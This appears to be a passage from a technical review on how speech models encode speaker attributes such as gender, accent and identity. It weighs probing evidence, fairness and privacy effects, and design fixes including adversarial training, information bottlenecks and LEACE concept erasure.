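Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) show in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* that it is easy to miss the right directions. They used two methods to find a small set of directions that holds the information about a person's gender in the text model BERT. A classifier could predict gender from either set as well as from the full vectors, but the sets were different, and with one of the methods, gender could still be predicted from the directions outside its set. A probe finds one place where the information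 is available, and there may be others. In HuBERT, none of the methods they tested could capture speaker identity in a compact set of directions that also worked for new speakers.

Accent poses a further difficulty because the cues that reveal it may also help the model tell words apart. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) read accent from wav2vec 2.0 with 96.3% accuracy, then halved the accent component of the model's vectors. The average error rate rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the accents with the lowest and highest error rates grew from 21.3 to 21.7 points. Changes this small, in one model and 700 recordings, are weak evidence that accent cues overlap with those that distinguish words, but they give developers reason to test whether reducing accent information makes transcripts fairer before assuming it does.

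### Why some groups get worse transcripts

Group probes may also measure the wrong kind of difference. A model may place one group's vectors for the vowel in "bit" consistently to one side of everyone else's, so that a classifier fitted to other speakers misclassifies them. Or it may centre the group's vectors on the right spot but scatter them so widely that some land among the vectors for the vowel in "bet". Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, tried to find out which problem causes unequal errors, using six speech encoders and voice commands recorded by 951 people.

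They first compared speech-sound classifiers trained on speakers from a single group with classifiers trained on the same number of speakers from a balanced mix. If a group's vectors were merely displaced, a classifier trained only on that group should recognise its speech sounds better. Single-group training slightly helped speakers with Latino and Asian accents, mostly in the early layers, but training on children alone did not help children. In the later layers, where recognition was best, the same groups did worst regardless of which group the classifier was trained on.

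The researchers then measured scatter directly, as the distance from each example of a sound to the three nearest examples of the same sound by the same speaker. Scatter was greater for children than for adults and greater for African American than for Caucasian speakers. In every model, sounds with more scatter were harder to recognise. Men and women had similar scatter, and their recognition scores differed by less than 1% in all six encoders, although gender is the easiest attribute to detect with a probe.

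A probe for age group can detect that children's vectors lie in a different region, but it does not measure how widely they spread, and the spread seems to matter more. This may be why a fine-tuning method designed to suppress speaker information in the late layers left both problems unchanged. Herron and colleagues suggest training methods that draw examples of the same sound closer together, but have not yet tested them. They make no causal claim. The software that marked where each sound begins may have worked less well for some groups, which would inflate their measured spread.

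This kind of inspection helps a developer more than a group probe does, because it measures something close to the error. It also weakens the case for removing speaker information to fix bad transcripts.

### When a model does use the voice

Some systems clearly use what a probe can read. The English words "I was born" don't indicate the speaker's gender, but a French translation has to use either the masculine *né* or the feminine *née*. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) compared three translation systems. A probe read the speaker's gender from the oldest design with a macro-F1 of 0.95, and that system chose the correct form for 79% of words referring to women. The probe scored only 0.54 on SeamlessM4T, a newer system, which is barely better than guessing. SeamlessM4T used the masculine for almost everyone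 and chose the correct form for 14% of words referring to women. Probe scores and translation accuracy rose together across systems and languages, with an R² of 0.99.

That correlation rests on three systems, which differ in many other ways. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested whether the voice itself affects the gender used in the translation, on the same older system and on another design. They masked small regions of the spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment, to find which ones pushed the translation toward one gender. Masking between 1% and 20% of the most influential regions switched the gender in 37 to 47% of examples. In those examples, at least, the sound of the voice determined the choice. The cues came more from the resonances of the vocal tract than from pitch, and many of those used by the more accurate system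 were in words such as "I".

However, even conclusive evidence that a model uses an attribute such as gender doesn't show whether it should, because using the attribute isn't always harmful. In these experiments, women fared worst with the system that had the least information about their gender. But a transgender woman whose voice sounds male to the software might fare better with a system that ignored her voice and asked for her gender instead.

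Whether a model uses an attribute can also depend on the format of the question. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave the audio language model Qwen2-Audio recordings with text that contradicted them, for example by claiming that a female speaker was male. A probe read the speaker's gender without error from the later layers of the audio encoder, but the researchers estimated that the text influenced the answer about 18 times as much as the sound. When they blocked the model from drawing on the false text while it wrote a free answer, the share of answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%. In multiple-choice questions, blocking the direct path from the text to the answer had no effect. Readable information can thus have little effect on answers in one format and determine them in another, so a test of whether a model uses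 it holds only for similar conditions.

### Why privacy and bias need different evidence

For privacy, it makes little difference whether the model uses the speaker information, because anyone who obtains the vectors can train a classifier to read that information from them.

A model's internal activity can reveal more about a speaker's health than its answers do. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, asked audio language models whether people describing a picture were cognitively healthy or impaired. They scored the results by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen impaired speaker above a healthy one, where guessing gives 0.5. The models' own answers scored between 0.67 and 0.84, while simple classifiers trained on their internal activity scored between 0.92 and 0.97. Some tests included a transcript,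 so part of the signal may have come from the words, and all these scores come from one collection of recordings. Even so, a company that tested only the answers would have underestimated what someone with access to the internal activity could learn. Answers also understate what the internal activity reveals about gender. In *Beyond Transcription*, a 2025 study of speech recognition models, Qwen2-Audio named the speaker's gender correctly only 87.8% of the time when asked.

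A speaker attribute that a probe can read from a model's vectors is dangerous only if someone can obtain those vectors, and an intruder who already has the recording has little need of them. Probes are therefore most informative about systems that store or transmit vectors instead of audio, where a developer might otherwise assume that the speaker information has been removed.

A probe that fails offers much weaker reassurance. Fucci and colleagues tried four kinds of probe on the same vectors from a system called ZeroSwot. One that kept only the largest value in each position across the recording scored 0.54 for gender. One that averaged the frames scored 0.76, and one that learned which frames to attend to scored 0.90. An auditor who used only the simplest probe would have reported that the vectors revealed almost nothing about gender. For a privacy test, developers should use the strongest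 probe that an attacker could plausibly train, though even if that probe fails, another might succeed.

A probe alone cannot show that a system treats speakers unfairly. Suppose an employer uses software to score recorded job interviews, and a probe can read the candidates' accents from the software's vectors. The software treats a candidate unfairly if her accent lowers her score, but the score might depend only on her answers. Even if the probe failed to read accents, they could still affect the score. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a 2025 study of image models that count objects, probes could read the count from some parts of the models where it no longer affected the answer, and recovered little from other parts that did affect the answer.

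Developers need both kinds of evidence for a system that could leak a person's accent and also rate her lower because of it. A developer who has only a probe score can act on the leak, for instance by deleting the vectors, but has learned almost nothing about whether the system rates people lower for their accents.

### General cautions about probes

Doubts about probes are older than most of this work on speech. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the problems that researchers had found in language models, along with their attempts to solve them. One problem is memorisation. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed to measure it by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn in no other way:

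selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe has high accuracy but low selectivity, its accuracy reflects what the probe learned more than what the model encodes. Hewitt and Liang designed the selectivity test for properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that how to apply it to whole sentences is less clear. A trait that stays constant through a recording poses a similar difficulty.

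Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. A complex probe may itself learn to derive the attribute from scattered cues, so many prefer simple linear probes. Others reply that the most capable probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. A compromise is to report *description length*, which accounts for both how well the probe predicts the labels and how complex it must be to do so. Considering the probe's purpose can resolve much of this disagreement, since someone studying how a model organises speech has reason to prefer a simple probe, while an attacker will use any probe that works.

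The choice of recordings can also mislead. In the collection that Zhao and colleagues used, interviewers prompted impaired speakers more often than healthy ones, so a classifier could have detected the diagnosis from the interviewer's voice. The researchers removed the interviewers' speech. Otherwise, they might have concluded that a model encodes dementia when it had only picked up the interviewers' prompting.

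Probes also require someone to choose an attribute in advance and find recordings labeled for it, so a clean set of results covers only the attributes tested. A company can probe for gender and age because many speakers have stated theirs. It has far fewer labeled recordings for early Parkinson's disease, and none for a trait nobody has thought of yet.

Belinkov's most fundamental caution is that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success does not show that the model relies on the same information. Attempts to test whether it does have had mixed results. In one study Belinkov describes, researchers used a probe to adjust a language model's vectors and improved its grammar, which suggests that the probe had found something the model used. In another, researchers removed properties that probes could read well, and the model often performed about as well without them.

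More recent work on a text model suggests that a model can use only part of what a probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into many small features. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most were also among those the model's answers were most sensitive to. Removing these shared features reversed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

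Despite these cautions, Belinkov concludes that probes support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another. A company choosing between two encoders could use such a comparison to decide which exposes less about its customers, provided it runs the same probes on the same recordings.

### What would settle whether a model uses an attribute

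To test whether the interview software uses accent, researchers would have to change the accent information in its vectors, leave everything else as it was, and measure whether its scores changed. Krishnan and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they removed gender information from a transcription model. Researchers would also need to check that a newly trained probe can no longer detect the original accent, because if it can, the change was incomplete. And they would need to check that the words are still intact, because a lower score might otherwise reflect a garbled answer.

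As a comparison, the researchers would then need to make changes of the same size that are unrelated to accent. Zhao and colleagues did this kind of test on Kimi-Audio. In the language-model part, they switched off the 0.5% of artificial neurons whose activity differed most between healthy and impaired speakers. This changed 88% of the model's correct "healthy" verdicts to "impaired". Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers changed 16%, so most of the effect was not general damage. Switching off the most influential sets also left the models' judgements of speaker gender unchanged. Only five of the eight models were reliable enough to test, and the method succeeded in three of those.

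In the same experiment, a few neurons largely controlled the model's verdict, but randomly chosen neurons were about as good as those few for reading the speaker's diagnosis. Designers who switched off the influential neurons could therefore change how a model treats a speaker while leaving her condition just as easy for an attacker to discover.

Researchers can also test for biased treatment without examining the model's internals. They can play the same words in two voices and compare the model's decisions, as He and colleagues did when they asked GPT-4o whom to promote. If the voices differ only in the attribute of interest, this test gives more direct evidence of unfair treatment than any probe does, and an outside auditor can run it. But it does not show which part of the representation produced the difference, which a developer needs to know to repair the model instead of withdrawing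 it.

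## Whether architecture and training choices change what is encoded

Step 3 of the argument is that developers can reduce harmful speaker information by designing a model differently. A design choice is most useful if developers can roughly predict its effect before they pay for training. Few companies pretrain their own encoder. Most choose a published one, fine-tune it, and decide which vectors leave the user's device or go into storage. Each of these decisions can change how much the system reveals about its speakers, but a choice that hides gender may not hide accent.

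### Choosing a pretrained model

Herron and colleagues compared three large models with about 300 million parameters each: WavLM, a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on English, and another pretrained on 53 languages. They also tested the base version of WavLM, about a third the size.

Herron and colleagues used recordings from two collections of smart-speaker commands, which Sonos and Meta designed for research on fairness in speech recognition. The Sonos collection has 170,000 commands with labels for gender, age group and dialect. Two of its eight dialect classes are for non-native speakers whose first language is Spanish or an Asian language. The Meta collection has only 26,500 commands, but its labels also cover ethnicity, socio-economic background and whether the person is a native speaker. Meta does not say which recordings come from the same person. To keep anyone from appearing in both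 the training and the test recordings, the researchers treated all people with the same combination of attributes as one speaker, which reduced 593 people to 146 groups.

To stop the probe from memorising speakers, Herron and colleagues added a side classifier that learned to identify the speaker from the five numbers to which the probe reduces each vector. They trained the probe and the classifier until both stopped improving, then reversed the classifier's influence so that further training removed the information that identified individuals. Using 10 or 50 numbers instead of five gave similar results.

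WavLM-large encoded the most about speaker groups, and more than WavLM-base for most attributes. Pretraining on 53 languages made little difference. On the 23,603 validation recordings that Chiu and colleagues used, probes on each model's best layer identified the speaker correctly 72 to 84% of the time for the six base-sized models and 95 to 99% for the five larger ones. WavLM-large, at 98.6%, matched five networks designed to recognise speakers, which all scored about 98%. Larger models also tend to have more training data and longer vectors, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

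Using only the last layer of a large model may not keep out speaker identity, because identity information rises again there in some of the large models that Chiu and colleagues tested. In the small wav2vec 2.0, identity was easiest to read at the ninth of twelve layers, while in most models it was easiest to read in the early layers. A developer would therefore have to test the particular model before relying on any rule about layers.

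The reasons one model encodes more speaker information than another are less clear. Herron and colleagues expected WavLM to encode much of it for two reasons. First, WavLM learns by predicting a category for each masked frame, as HuBERT does, while wav2vec 2.0 learns to distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. Second, WavLM's developers overlaid its training recordings with unrelated audio, so the model had to learn to tell sources apart.

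*Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) casts doubt on the first reason. HuBERT is trained in rounds. The categories for the first round come from clustering simple acoustic measurements, and those for the second come from clustering the first model's vectors. Each round trains a new model from scratch. Huo and Dunbar trained HuBERT for two rounds with its own objective, and did the same with wav2vec 2.0's objective, which uses decoys. The number of rounds made a large difference, while the objective made little. After one round, the correlation between vectors and speaker identity was highest in the final layers. It dropped sharply there after two rounds and further after three, while information about words increased. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as the two rounds combined still resembled the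 first-round models, so longer training does not explain the drop.

Repeating the rounds is therefore one of the few pretraining choices with a demonstrated effect on speaker identity, though each round requires another full training run. Huo and Dunbar used only base-sized models and measured correlations, so it is unknown how much harder repeated rounds would make an attacker's task. Their result also suggests that WavLM's lead comes more from the overlaid audio, or some other difference between the models, than from its objective.

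Systems that detect sounds such as breaking glass or coughing use other encoders, which also reveal who is speaking. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2026) trained a classifier on one two-second clip from each of five people. The classifier identified the right person 72% of the time using vectors from the CLAP encoder and 43% using vectors from YAMNet, compared with 20% for guessing. CLAP has the shortest vectors of the four encoders compared, so short vectors don't guarantee privacy. Five speakers are too few to rank the encoders reliably, but a developer can run this kind of test in an afternoon before building on an encoder.

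### What fine-tuning for transcription leaves in place

Herron and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on Common Voice recordings, some for transcription and some for speaker identification. After tuning for transcription, gender and age became much harder to read in the middle and later layers. Dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status stayed about as readable as before, though native-speaker status became easier to read toward the last layers. Tuning for speaker identification kept gender and age readable into much later layers but had no such effect on the other three.

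They attribute this to fine-tuning discarding information the task does not need. Gender and age show mostly in the pitch and timbre of a voice, which a transcription system can ignore once it has identified the speech sounds. But it may need to keep track of dialect and native-speaker status to turn different pronunciations into the same written words.

If this explanation is right, developers can take an attribute they haven't probed, ask whether it changes how people pronounce words or only how their voices sound, and predict how fine-tuning will affect it. But Herron and colleagues arrived at the explanation after seeing the results, and it rests on a handful of attributes. Ethnicity adds little support, because probes could barely detect it in the first place. The hypothesis would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the result for a new attribute, such as a speech disorder that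 affects articulation but not pitch.

A company that makes dictation software therefore gets some protection for gender and age without extra measures, as long as it stores or transmits only vectors from the late layers. It gets almost no protection for accent, and it cannot count on protection for identity, since Shen and colleagues could still read identity at the top of a transcription model.

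### Training against a speaker classifier

Developers can also penalise speaker information directly during training. Methods that change the training are the largest category in the survey of fairness research by Lin and colleagues, and many of them use *adversarial training*, in which two parts of a network work against each other:

1. The encoder turns a recording into vectors. One branch of the network predicts the words from them, and another branch, the speaker classifier, predicts which of the training speakers is talking.
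2. The training software calculates how each weight in the network would have to change to reduce the errors of each branch. These directions of change are called *gradients*.
3. The speaker classifier follows its gradient and gets better at recognising speakers.
4. Before that gradient reaches the encoder, a *gradient reversal layer* flips its sign. The encoder therefore changes in the direction that makes speakers harder to recognise, while it also follows the ordinary gradient from the branch that predicts the words.

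In effect, training adjusts the encoder to minimise

transcription error − α × speaker-classification error

where α sets how much hiding the speaker counts against getting the words right. Ideally, training ends with vectors that give good transcripts and leave the classifier guessing.

In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) tested whether adversarial training would protect privacy if an encoder on the user's device sent only its vectors to a server. When they trained the encoder only for transcription, a classifier identified the correct speaker from 251 known speakers in 46.3% of recordings, about half the rate for ordinary acoustic features. With strong adversarial training, the rate fell to 2.5%.

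But an attacker may want to know whether two recordings come from the same person, even if that person played no part in the training. Srivastava and colleagues therefore trained a new speaker recogniser on the protected vectors and tested it on 29 other people. They measured the *equal error rate*, the error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50%, so a higher figure means better protection. Adversarial training lowered it from 23.1% to 19.6%, so new speakers became slightly easier to recognise. The word error rate also rose, from 10.9% to 12.5%. Ordinary training for transcription had done far more for privacy, raising the equal error rate from 5.7% for the acoustic features to 23.1%.

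Srivastava and colleagues give several possible reasons, including that the classifier was too weak, that it saw too few speakers, and that its task was to name known speakers rather than compare new ones. Later work gives some support to the first. Herron and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier was a less effective adversary than a more complex one. In *SISER*, Choi, Kang and Kim (2026) used adversarial training to recognise emotions in new speakers' voices. Replacing a simple speaker classifier with a state-of-the-art one raised accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points in one of their ten test splits.

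Choi and colleagues also changed what the encoder aims for. Reversing the gradient rewards any wrong answer. If the classifier mistakes Anna for Ben every time, its error is high, but anyone who notices the pattern can still pick out Anna. They instead trained the encoder to maximise the *entropy* of the classifier's answer:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that the classifier assigns to speaker k, and H is highest when the classifier assigns every speaker the same probability. Accuracy in classifying four emotions was 56.5% with no speaker penalty, 57.0% with gradient reversal and 60.6% with entropy. Choi and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy as a sign that more speaker information was removed, but they don't report trying to identify speakers from the final vectors. Their data also come from only ten actors. The experiment shows that the method can improve emotion recognition,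 but not whether it protects privacy.

Adversarial training has since given better results with new speakers, though in a much easier task. In *From Sound to Occupancy*, Chae and Son (2026) designed a sensor that listens for typing, coughing and other signs that an office is in use. A small encoder on the device turns each second of sound into a vector of 32 numbers and sends it to a server. Attacks on these vectors recovered at most 1% of the spoken words, but they picked out the right speaker from 40 people absent from the encoder's training in 69 to 77% of utterances. Chae and Son tried three defenses: adversarial training combined with a step that subtracts background noise, shortening the vector to eight numbers, and sending only the probabilities of 16 types of sound. All three lowered the attacker's success to between 38 and 55% without hurting detection, but that is still at least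 15 times the rate for guessing. Shortening the vector worked without an adversary, but a transcription system could not easily do the same because it has to preserve the words.

Adversarial training affects the encoding of speaker groups in much the same way as ordinary fine-tuning. Herron and colleagues attached a speaker classifier with a reversed gradient near the top of their transcription models, at layer 21 of 24 in the large ones. Gender and age became even harder to read in the later layers, while dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status hardly changed. Attaching an ordinary classifier at layer 10, to make the model keep speaker information, made gender and age easier to read and again had little effect on the other attributes. Herron and colleagues point out that transcription is most unequal for the groups these methods barely affect. A developer who used adversarial training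 to make transcripts fairer would therefore mainly change how the model encodes gender and age, which matter least for that purpose.

Group information may survive because it moves into directions that the classifier does not use. Herron and colleagues compared the directions along which group averages differ with those along which individual speakers' averages differ. At layer 10, the two sets of directions overlapped strongly. At layer 21, the direction separating native from non-native speakers overlapped little with the main directions separating individuals, so hiding speakers' identities would not hide whether they were native speakers. The same was true of gender in the Sonos recordings, which puzzled the researchers because gender had become harder to detect.

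One suggested remedy is to train the classifier to predict accent labels instead of speaker names. Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, tried something similar with speaker embeddings, the vectors that a bank might use to verify callers. They trained on Common Voice recordings with separate adversaries for gender, age and accent. As they increased the weight of the adversaries from 1 to 5, a linear probe's accuracy for gender fell from 85% to 67%. The scores for age and accent were already low and barely changed with a more flexible probe. Over the full range of weights, from 0.2 to 5, the equal error rate for verifying speakers rose from 24% to 40%, too high for a bank to use the embeddings. Four in five of the speakers were men, so these accuracies don't reliably show how much gender information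 remained.

Olijslager and colleagues also split the embedding into two parts, one meant to hold demographic information and the other the rest. This reduced gender information further, but verification with the second part was close to guessing. They conclude that some of the features that distinguish individuals also reveal their gender. Bourrel and colleagues cite a verification system that conceals attributes and still works, which suggests that concealing them need not always harm verification so much.

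### Passing less information through

An adversary removes only what its classifier looks for. A *bottleneck* works the other way round, by limiting everything that passes through and exempting what the task needs. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders*, left a pretrained encoder unchanged and trained a small network on top of it, which turns the vector for each frame into a new one of 128 numbers. They minimised

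transcription error + β × information kept

The second term measures how far each new vector departs from random noise, so every detail the vector keeps about the recording raises the total unless that detail improves the transcript enough to offset the increase. The method requires no labels for speaker, gender or any other attribute, and 17 hours of transcribed speech were enough.

Probes could recover almost nothing about the speaker from the new vectors. For the large wav2vec 2.0 model tuned for transcription, a probe on the original vectors identified which of 24 speakers was talking with 98% accuracy and their gender with 100% accuracy. On the new vectors, accuracy was 6% for identity and 51% for gender, close to chance (4% and 50%). The word error rate of a simple transcription probe rose only from 14% to 15%. Results were similar for seven other encoders, including Whisper's. Among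 these, the encoders not already tuned for transcription gave better transcripts with the new vectors than with the original ones.

Narrowing the vector to 128 numbers was not enough by itself to remove most of the speaker information. When Mohebbi and colleagues dropped the information term for the small wav2vec 2.0 model, a probe on the vector identified the speaker 90% of the time, compared with 7% when they included it. Including the term also raised the word error rate from 34% to 48%. The term's weight, β, needs careful tuning. With β fixed at 0.1 or 0.3, too much speaker information remained, and at 0.5 or above the network failed to learn transcription, so the researchers raised β gradually from 0.1 to 1.

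These are the best results for any of the design choices, but the tests left out the cases where other methods failed. Mohebbi and colleagues probed for the same 24 speakers in training and testing, so nobody knows whether the new vectors would resist the kind of attack that defeated Srivastava and colleagues' encoder. They also did not probe for accent or dialect. If transcription needs accent cues, as Herron and colleagues suspect, a bottleneck that keeps the information needed for transcription may keep those cues too. The original encoder also still computes its own vectors, so the protection depends on deleting those vectors.

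Mohebbi and colleagues then trained a second bottleneck to keep the acoustic information that helps recognise emotion. For the large wav2vec 2.0 model without tuning, the speaker could be identified from the bottleneck's vectors 26% of the time, compared with 98% for the encoder's vectors, and emotion recognition became slightly more accurate. A company that wants to measure emotion could therefore store much less information about identity by keeping the bottleneck's vectors instead of the encoder's, although 26% is still six times the rate for guessing.

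Developers also shrink the networks themselves, usually to save money. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, studied how this affects a different property: whether a model places some groups' voices closer to positive emotional speech than others. For each speaker, they took the average similarity of the speaker's vector to recordings of positive emotion and subtracted the average similarity to recordings of negative emotion. Their bias score compares the results for two groups, such as women and men:

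d = (average for group 1 − average for group 2) / standard deviation over both groups

By convention, a bias score of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The base version of wav2vec 2.0 scored 1.21 for gender, with women's voices closer to positive speech, and the large version scored 0.58. Of two smaller versions with about 20 million parameters each, the one with twelve narrow layers scored 0.85 and the one with three wide layers scored 0.07. HuBERT showed a similar but weaker difference between the two shapes. Longer pretraining increased the bias.

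Compressing a finished model had mixed effects. Row pruning, which removes rows from some of the model's weight matrices, reduced all three biases measured in wav2vec 2.0 (gender, age and nationality). It also raised the error rate for recognising speech sounds from 5.7% to 8.9% at a moderate setting and 17.3% at the strongest. *Distillation*, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, generally made the gender bias worse. Such biases could matter to the call-centre employee whose software scores "warmth". They don't show how well a model protects privacy, because it can place men and women equally close to positive speech and still keep them perfectly distinguishable.

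### Effects and costs compared

The table compares the main choices. "Untested" means that the studies discussed here did not measure the effect.

| Choice | Speaker identity | Gender and age | Accent, dialect and native-speaker status | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller pretrained model | Lower, but still 72 to 84% recognised | Gender still almost fully readable | Mostly somewhat lower in WavLM | More transcription errors: 6% against 3% for tuned wav2vec 2.0 |
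| More rounds of pretraining | Lower in the last layers | Untested | Untested | A full training run for each round |
| Fine-tuning for transcription | Lower, but still readable | Much lower in later layers | Little change | Late layers become less useful for recognising emotion |
| Adversarial training on speaker names | Known speakers hidden; mixed results for new ones | Lower still | Little change | Word error rate up from 10.9% to 12.5% in one system |
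| Adversarial training on attributes, for speaker embeddings | Verification much worse | Gender lower, age little changed | Accent little changed | Verification may become unusable |
| Text bottleneck | Near guessing for 24 known speakers | Gender near guessing, age untested | Untested | Word error rate up by 1 to 3 points in tuned models |
| Row pruning | Untested | Weaker link with emotion in wav2vec 2.0 | Weaker link with emotion in wav2vec 2.0 | Speech-sound errors up from 5.7% to between 8.9 and 17.3% |

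Developers can therefore reduce gender information fairly reliably, at least where the task does not need it. How well they can hide a speaker's identity depends on the attacker, and no choice in the table has been shown to remove accent information. These findings suggest that one design is unlikely to address both privacy and unequal transcription accuracy.

### Effects that outputs would not have revealed

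People who use the system can notice some of the drawbacks in the table, such as more errors in their transcripts or, for a bank, no longer being able to verify customers. Most of the benefits can be seen only by inspecting the model. A transcript looks the same whether or not the vectors behind it reveal the speaker's gender, so Herron and colleagues could not have found the split between gender and dialect by reading transcripts or counting errors.

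Judging models by their outputs alone can favour the design that protects speakers less. Mohebbi and colleagues tested two versions of the text bottleneck. The one without the information term produced better transcripts, so a developer who compared only word error rates would have chosen it, even though nine in ten speakers could be identified from it. Srivastava and colleagues' two strengths of adversarial training gave the same word error rate, 12.5%, but new speakers were easier to recognise after the stronger training.

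Inspection helped in these cases only because the researchers ran the right test. If Srivastava and colleagues had tested only for known speakers, they would have recommended the stronger setting, and its users would have sent a server vectors that made them easier to identify than before.

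## Whether speaker information can be removed once it is found

A developer who finds speaker information in a finished model can try to remove it without retraining the model by using *concept erasure*. This mathematical operation removes information about one property, such as gender, from the model's vectors while changing the rest as little as possible. It takes far less computation than adversarial training, and the developer can fit the eraser with the same labelled recordings used to train a probe. Researchers call any information that remains after erasure *leakage*.

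### How linear erasure works

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that such a classifier can learn to tell groups apart only if the groups' average vectors differ. The classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. Under the usual convex training objectives, it can therefore do no better on the real vectors than it would if each were replaced with its group's average. If all the groups have the same average, these replacements are identical, so the classifier cannot learn to tell the groups apart.

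Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest one, measured by the average squared change to the vectors. It takes four steps:

1. Whiten the vectors, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Find the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with the label. With two groups there is only one, which runs from one group's average to the other's.
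3. Subtract each vector's component in those directions.
4. Undo the whitening.

In one formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, r(x) is the erased one, and μ is the average of all vectors. W is the whitening matrix, computed from the covariance of the vectors, and its pseudoinverse W⁺ undoes the whitening. The matrix P projects a whitened vector onto the directions that covary with the label.

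Suppose a model gives each recording only two numbers, and the collection has two women and two men. The overall average is (0, 0), so μ drops out. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, but the first varies twice as much as the second, so halving the first is enough to whiten the data. (Full whitening would also rescale both coordinates by the same factor, which cancels out in step 4.)

| Recording | Original vector | Whitened | Gender direction removed | Whitening undone |
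|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | (34, −9) | (17, −9) | (7, −14) | (14, −14) |
| Second woman | (6, 19) | (3, 19) | (−7, 14) | (−14, 14) |
| First man | (−18, −7) | (−9, −7) | (1, −2) | (2, −2) |
| Second man | (−22, −3) | (−11, −3) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 2) |

After whitening, the women average (10, 5) and the men (−10, −5), so the gender direction is (2, 1). The first woman's whitened values are (17, −9). Multiplying them by (2, 1) and adding gives 17 × 2 + (−9) × 1 = 25. Dividing by 2² + 1² = 5 gives 5, her component in the gender direction, and subtracting 5 × (2, 1) from (17, −9) leaves (7, −14). In the last column, both groups average (0, 0). The average squared change is 425. Projecting out the line between the two original averages, without whitening, would also have made the averages equal, but with an average squared change of 478.

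Some information about the speakers' sex survives erasure in this example. The women's erased vectors lie far from the centre and the men's lie close to it, so a classifier that measures distance from the centre sorts all four correctly. A straight cut placed by hand between the first man and the first woman also gets three out of four right, because the proof concerns the losses that classifiers normally minimise in training, not raw accuracy. The proof therefore guarantees only that no linear classifier trained in the usual way can do better than guessing on the data used to fit the eraser. It does not cover nonlinear classifiers or new speakers.

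Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using vectors from the text model BERT. After they erased gender, a linear probe could predict it no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference between women and men in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the difference rose to 0.158. A company that fine-tunes its product after erasing gender could likewise lose much of the fairness it gained.

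### Erasing gender from transcription models

In 2024, Krishnan and colleagues applied LEACE to large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT that had already been fine-tuned for transcription. This experiment led them to hope for speaker-blind vectors. To test whether the models could do without gender information, they had to erase it at every layer, since the next layer might rebuild it after a single erasure. They used a procedure that Belrose and colleagues call *concept scrubbing*. They fitted an eraser to the first layer's vectors, passed the erased vectors to the second layer, fitted a new eraser to that layer's output, and continued to the top layer.

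A linear probe at the input of each layer scored close to chance, which confirmed that the erasure had worked. At the output of the early layers, however, another linear probe could predict gender almost as well as before the erasure. A small neural network could still predict gender from the erased vectors, especially in the early layers, which partly explains this result. A Transformer layer is also nonlinear, so it can turn the remaining information back into a form that a linear probe can detect. The last two layers did not do this, and gender stayed erased for linear probes.

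Krishnan and colleagues then looked at individual frames to find out why. In the early layers, gender was readable throughout the recording. In the last four layers of the fine-tuned models, it almost disappeared from the middle frames and was concentrated in the first and last frames, which often contain only silence. A probe trained on the first frame also worked on the last, so both store gender in the same directions. The models seem to use these frames to store information no longer needed for the surrounding words. A developer who keeps only last-layer vectors might therefore get some protection by discarding the first and last frames, though the researchers did not test this.

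The removal reduced transcription accuracy more for HuBERT than for wav2vec 2.0. On LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, the word error rate rose from 2.76% to 2.77% for wav2vec 2.0 and from 2.07% to 2.90% for HuBERT. On TIMIT, in which speakers of various American dialects read sentences, it rose from 23.96% to 24.18% for wav2vec 2.0 and from 19.23% to 21.57% for HuBERT.

Krishnan and colleagues describe these as "minimal impacts". That is fair for wav2vec 2.0, but after the erasure HuBERT made 40% more errors on the LibriSpeech audiobooks, or about eight more per thousand words. HuBERT went from being more accurate than wav2vec 2.0 on these recordings to being less accurate. A company that sells dictation software would probably not accept such a loss without a strong reason.

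The extra errors may mean that HuBERT uses gender to transcribe speech, or that the erasure also damaged information about the words. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can erase random directions at every layer and compare the results. Belrose and colleagues did this when they erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from text models. In the smallest LLaMA model they tested, random erasure left the prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte, while LEACE raised it to 1.73. An older eraser, which removes the same linear information less precisely, raised it to 3.24, so some of that damage came from the method rather than the loss of the concept. Krishnan and colleagues report no comparison with random directions.

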